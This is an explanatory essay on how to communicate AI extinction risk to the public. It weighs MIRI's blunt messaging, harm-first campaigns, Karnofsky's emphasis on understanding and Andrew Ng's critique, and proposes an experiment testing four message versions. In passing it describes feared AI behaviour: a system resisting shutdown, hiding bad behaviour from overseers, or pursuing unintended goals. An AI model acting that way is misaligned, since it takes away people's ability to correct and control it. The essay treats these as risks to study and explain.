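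That last reason is the most persuasive. Soares illustrates it in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* with SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Someone who helped draft it thought a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. Nobody who believed that AI might kill everyone would ask for an annual report, he argued, so politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

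Soares also points to the praise his book received before publication. Five of the about seven national security professionals his team approached praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and he concedes that the evidence is partly filtered. The praise also reflects what well-connected people thought of a whole book, so it is weak evidence of what the general public will understand from the cover.

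The main objection is that a blunt statement can be sincere and still mislead. MIRI (2025) quotes the book's assurance that "We do not mean that as hyperbole", and there is no reason to doubt it. But readers will be wrong if they assume that AI researchers in general share the view in the title. The title also omits that MIRI wants people to build smarter-than-human systems once they know how to do so safely, which might reassure readers. MIRI says this in a footnote to its strategy, where it adds that it would be tragic if humanity never built them.

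MIRI planned for some of this loss by pairing a short book with a detailed online reference, but that helps only the people who read the reference. In December 2025 MIRI also said it needed to hire someone to measure which of its messages work. Because its stated goal is a world in which "people understand the basic situation", that person would have to measure understanding as well as views and endorsements.

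### Start with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked extinction last, would start with harms that people already recognise. Their best argument is that outrage over a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and that regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to "the environment", a single lasting cause that grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy.

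A British trial supports the claim that nearby harms move people more. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The index appears to set the top harm at 100, so extinction's score shows that it moved people less than other harms did, but doesn't show that it moved hardly anyone. Jobs came first in the American test but not in the British one, so the best opening may depend on the country or on how researchers measure success.

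The weak point is the move from concern about chatbots to rules that address catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign could end in age limits or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any useful powers. An age limit on chatbots, for example, would do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. The LessWrong post, which favours the same strategy, describes the overlap between chatbot rules and rules for catastrophic risk as its least proven claim.

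The strategy also relies partly on a bias called the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues say that it leads people to think deaths like the teenager's are more common than they may be, and recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good advice for winning support, but a message that works this way makes people's estimates less accurate.

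### Teach people to hold their own

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets a higher standard. He wants people to understand the danger well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion. He also warns that a half-understood message can do harm. Suppose you tell a friend that AI will be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The power is easier to grasp than the danger, so your friend may decide that their country should build it first.

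Soares recounts that J. D. Vance, asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, said he did not know, because China might not pause too. To counter this reasoning, Karnofsky suggests explaining how an AI system could harm the people who built it, since that removes much of the reason to race. He also wants people to know that a system might learn to hide its bad behaviour. Otherwise, when alarming incidents become rarer, they may conclude that somebody has solved the problem.

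This is the only one of the four recommendations that makes understanding the goal, but it takes a lot of time. Karnofsky prefers repeated conversations with people who already trust the speaker to posts that go viral, and no campaign can have those conversations with a whole electorate. His evidence is also limited, because he says he has seen messages backfire several times but that he shouldn't give the details. Still, an explanation can be short, as Ranney and Clark showed by explaining the greenhouse effect in 35 words.

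### Warn less

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded an AI education company, argues that alarm misinforms people and leads to bad rules. He compares AI to nuclear power, saying that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy, governments built too few reactors, and millions of people died early from the air pollution that other fuels caused. He also thinks the public has a far worse impression of data centres' environmental impact than the facts justify. If he is right, people are badly misinformed about the topic that did best in the British trial.

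Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He saves his criticism for organisations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. By that standard, MIRI does better than a campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs because jobs poll well. Soares makes much the same complaint about his allies, whose watered-down arguments he thinks seem "fishy".

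In Ng's view, fear of nuclear power was harmful because it was overblown. His comparison assumes that fear of AI is overblown too, which is what he needs to prove. If the danger from AI is large, too little alarm could do far more harm than too much. He also gives no evidence that the messages he criticises made anyone's beliefs less accurate. His claim that the AI community "beat back" the extinction argument looks weaker now, because by September 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

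### Should a communicator inform or persuade?

Researchers in risk communication have a similar dispute. In 2020 Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed five rules for experts who present evidence, which Kerr and colleagues list:

- inform people instead of persuading them
- offer balance, but not false balance
- disclose uncertainties
- state how good the evidence is
- warn people about misinformation before they meet it.

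Kerr and colleagues tested the rules on a subject close to Ng's comparison. They randomly assigned 1,034 British adults to read either a persuasive case for a new nuclear power station, based on government documents, or a balanced text that followed the rules. Readers trusted the balanced text (4.92 against 4.70 out of seven) and its producers (4.63 against 4.35) slightly more. But the persuasive text produced significantly more support for the power station. The better choice therefore depends on whether a campaigner wants support or trust.

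The main results do not show which text taught people more, though readers felt they had understood both about equally well. Following the rules can also make a text too long to be a short message. In the trial's other experiment, on vaccines, it increased the length from 289 words to 542.

Reyna would prefer communicators to commit to an accurate interpretation of the evidence and show the basis for it. She distinguishes this from persuasion, which she defines as an attempt to change people's values. By that definition, a doctor who tells a patient that their risk of a heart attack is high and explains why is informing them, but would be persuading them by telling them to care more about living longer.

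The two sides are closer than they seem. In *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, Blastland (2021) accepts that there is no hard line between informing and persuading, and that shouting "get out or die!" in a burning theatre is plainly in the public interest. Kerr and colleagues point out that a text could disclose all the risks and uncertainties and still recommend a choice. Such a text would satisfy Reyna and break only the first of the five rules, but Kerr and colleagues did not test one.

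In the AI version of the theatre example, Yudkowsky and Soares believe the theatre is on fire, and if it is, they are right to shout. Ng believes someone has mistaken a harmless smell for a fire. Experts in communication can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is.

### Who may choose the gist?

Reyna's approach depends on a communicator who is well informed and honest. Nearly everyone who knows enough about AI to state the gist has a stake in what the public concludes. AI companies know the most, but *We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* argues that they discuss risks to satisfy regulators and partners, and rarely to prepare the public.

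People's interests can also bias what they say about the messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has started a political fund on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among the industry figures who blamed "doomers" for a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's home. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but that does not show that the book caused the attack.

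Campaigners have interests too. MIRI raises money to warn people about AI risk, and planned to spend about $3.2 million of its roughly $8 million budget on outreach in 2026. It says the book has cost far more than it earned, so greed is an unlikely motive. The more realistic worry is that an organisation set up to warn people will find it hard to notice evidence that a warning is wrong or overstated.

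A national academy or respected journal could write and test the message. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests that such institutions could step back from the debate and remind all sides of the basic principles of risk management. An academy would be more independent than a company or a campaign, but its members would disagree about AI as other researchers do. If they voted on the message, it would reflect the majority's view, and a compromise might be too vague to help anyone.

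A more practical rule would be to separate the facts in a message from its conclusions. People who disagree about the danger could jointly approve the factual sentences, such as how a system might escape control and what researchers said in a survey. Each side could then add its own signed conclusion and state its interests. Richards and colleagues could probably agree with Soares on an accurate description of the feared mechanism, even though they think it very unlikely to happen. Readers would see each side's conclusion and know which parts both sides accept.

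The Center for AI Safety already advises speakers to avoid hyperbole, admit uncertainty, mention that experts disagree and offer some hope so that listeners don't just feel helpless. Its own 22-word statement does not mention the disagreement, which shows how hard the advice is to follow in one sentence.

### One message in four versions

The versions below begin with the same slogan. It says "could", which MIRI would consider too weak and Ng too alarming.

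| Version | What it says | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Advanced AI could wipe out humanity. | 6 |
| Slogan and range | The slogan, then: In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' middle estimate for this, or for a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% to 10%, depending on the question. | 35 |
| Slogan and mechanism | The slogan, then: Developers train AI on examples and feedback, so they cannot be sure what it will try to do. A system far more capable than people might pursue something nobody intended and stop us from switching it off. | 43 |
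| Slogan, mechanism and disagreement | The previous version, then: Researchers disagree about the danger: in a 2022 survey, a quarter saw no chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and nearly half saw at least a 10% chance. | 73 |

The slogan will probably make a catastrophe seem slightly more possible, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it gives readers no reason to change their ideas about how AI works, so those who picture killer robots will keep picturing them, and those who think computers only follow instructions will dismiss the warning. If Karnofsky is right, a few readers will also want their own country to build advanced AI first.

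Adding the range should pull people's estimates towards 5% to 10%. This would lower many people's estimates, since the average starting estimate in the AI Impacts polls was 24%. The range runs between the median answers to differently worded questions, but readers may think that nearly all researchers gave answers within it. It could therefore improve readers' estimates while leaving them with a false idea of how much experts agree.

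Describing the mechanism in two clear sentences should produce the largest gain in what people can explain. It will probably teach less than Ranney and Clark's 400 words did, and change people's estimates and policy preferences only a little. Keeping it brief has some support, since George Washington University reports that a simple explanation of why a claim is false discouraged sharing more than a list of facts did. But such a short description may make readers feel they understand more than they do.

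Only the longest version tells readers that experts disagree. This may make it less persuasive, because audiences tend to trust a source less when experts contradict each other, and some readers will believe whichever experts they like. But sceptics trusted the balanced texts more in both of Kerr and colleagues' experiments, so mentioning the disagreement could either raise or lower trust. People are also most likely to stop reading this version halfway, because it is 73 words long.

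### The missing experiment

Before testing the four versions on thousands of people, researchers should show them to about ten people at a time and ask what each version means, as the team behind the bowel-cancer leaflet did. This costs very little and would probably show whether readers misunderstand the range.

The researchers would then randomly assign people to read one of the versions or, as a control, 73 words about weather forecasting. Longer messages might do better just because people spend more time on them. The range and mechanism versions are similar in length, so comparing them would show how much the content matters.

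To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 16 ÷ d² people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, that is

16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all five.

If a quarter of participants do not return for a later test, the study has to start with about 10,700. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited about as many across their three experiments. A study of that size would still be too small to detect an effect of about 0.05, the size of the climate consensus message's effect on worry.

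Participants would answer questions about several outcomes:

- **Knowledge.** Does superintelligence exist yet? Must an AI system be conscious to be dangerous? How might AI cause a catastrophe? People who disagree about the danger would approve the answer key, and the markers would not know which version each person had read.
- **Coherence.** How likely is it that somebody builds a superintelligence this century, that it kills everyone if they do, and that both happen? Someone who answers 30% and 20% to the first two should say about 6% to the third.
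- **Expert opinion.** Out of 100 AI researchers, how many would see no chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and how many at least a 10% chance? The 2022 survey gives answers of about 25 and 48.
- **Policy.** Would they support compulsory testing if it delayed useful products by six months, or a ban on superintelligence if it delayed possible cures? Should their own country try to build it first?

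Researchers should also measure worry, but should not treat a rise or a fall as a success.

After people have chosen which policies to support, researchers could also ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be before they accepted each one. By the bus driver's thresholds, for example, someone who puts the chance at 5% should support testing and oppose the ban. Someone with other values could consistently do the reverse. Researchers could then check whether a message helps people decide in line with their own beliefs, without having to know which policy is right. Fuzzy-trace theorists might object that people do not decide by comparing percentages and will invent a threshold when asked. Invented thresholds would add noise to every group's answers, but a large difference between the groups would still be informative.

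Everyone would answer the questions again two weeks later, when most people would have forgotten the message's exact wording. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people will remember an explanation longer than a label, according to the summary of the theory in *Predicting User Engagement in Health Misinformation Correction on Social Media Platforms*.

Participants would then read a misleading article and answer again. Half would read that AI does only what its programmers tell it and that no serious expert is worried. The other half would read that all experts expect AI to kill everyone by 2030. The researchers would use both articles because a message that protects people only against false reassurance might just have made them harder to calm down. With 800 people from each group reading each article, the researchers could detect differences of about 0.14 standard deviations.

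The tobacco warning that Cook and colleagues tested gives some reason to think the longest AI message might also protect readers from being misled. A reader who knows that researchers disagree has grounds to doubt anyone who claims they all agree.

### Results for and against simplification

The most useful comparison is between the six-word slogan and the 73-word version. Researchers should record in advance what they would conclude from each result, so nobody can decide afterwards that a rise in worry was the goal.

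| Outcome after two weeks | Would favour the slogan | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how harm could happen | As good as the longest version | No better than the control |
| Knowing that experts disagree | As good as the longest version | Worse than the control |
| Matching policies to their own estimates | As good as the longest version | Worse than the control |
| Reading a misleading article | Answers stay about the same | Answers swing towards whichever article they read |

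If the slogan raised worry and support for a ban but failed on these outcomes, it would have persuaded people without informing them. MIRI might accept that trade-off if it believes there is little time left, but it could not then claim that the slogan had helped people understand the situation.

A result in between seems more likely. The mechanism version might match the longest one on everything except knowledge of expert opinion. That would support cutting the survey figures from a poster about how AI could go wrong, but not from one meant to win support for a ban. If readers of the longest version knew more but made less consistent choices, that version would be too complicated, and a shorter one would be better even for someone who cares only about informing people.

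The experiment would still favor long messages, because it pays people to read them. On a street, more people will finish a six-word message than a 73-word one. Suppose 10,000 people pass a poster. If 9,000 read the slogan and 1% of them learn something true from it, it teaches 90 people. If only 2,000 finish the longer version but 10% of them learn something true, it teaches 200. The longer poster teaches more people in this invented case, but it would teach fewer if under 900 people finished it. Researchers could measure how many people finish each version by running them as online advertisements.
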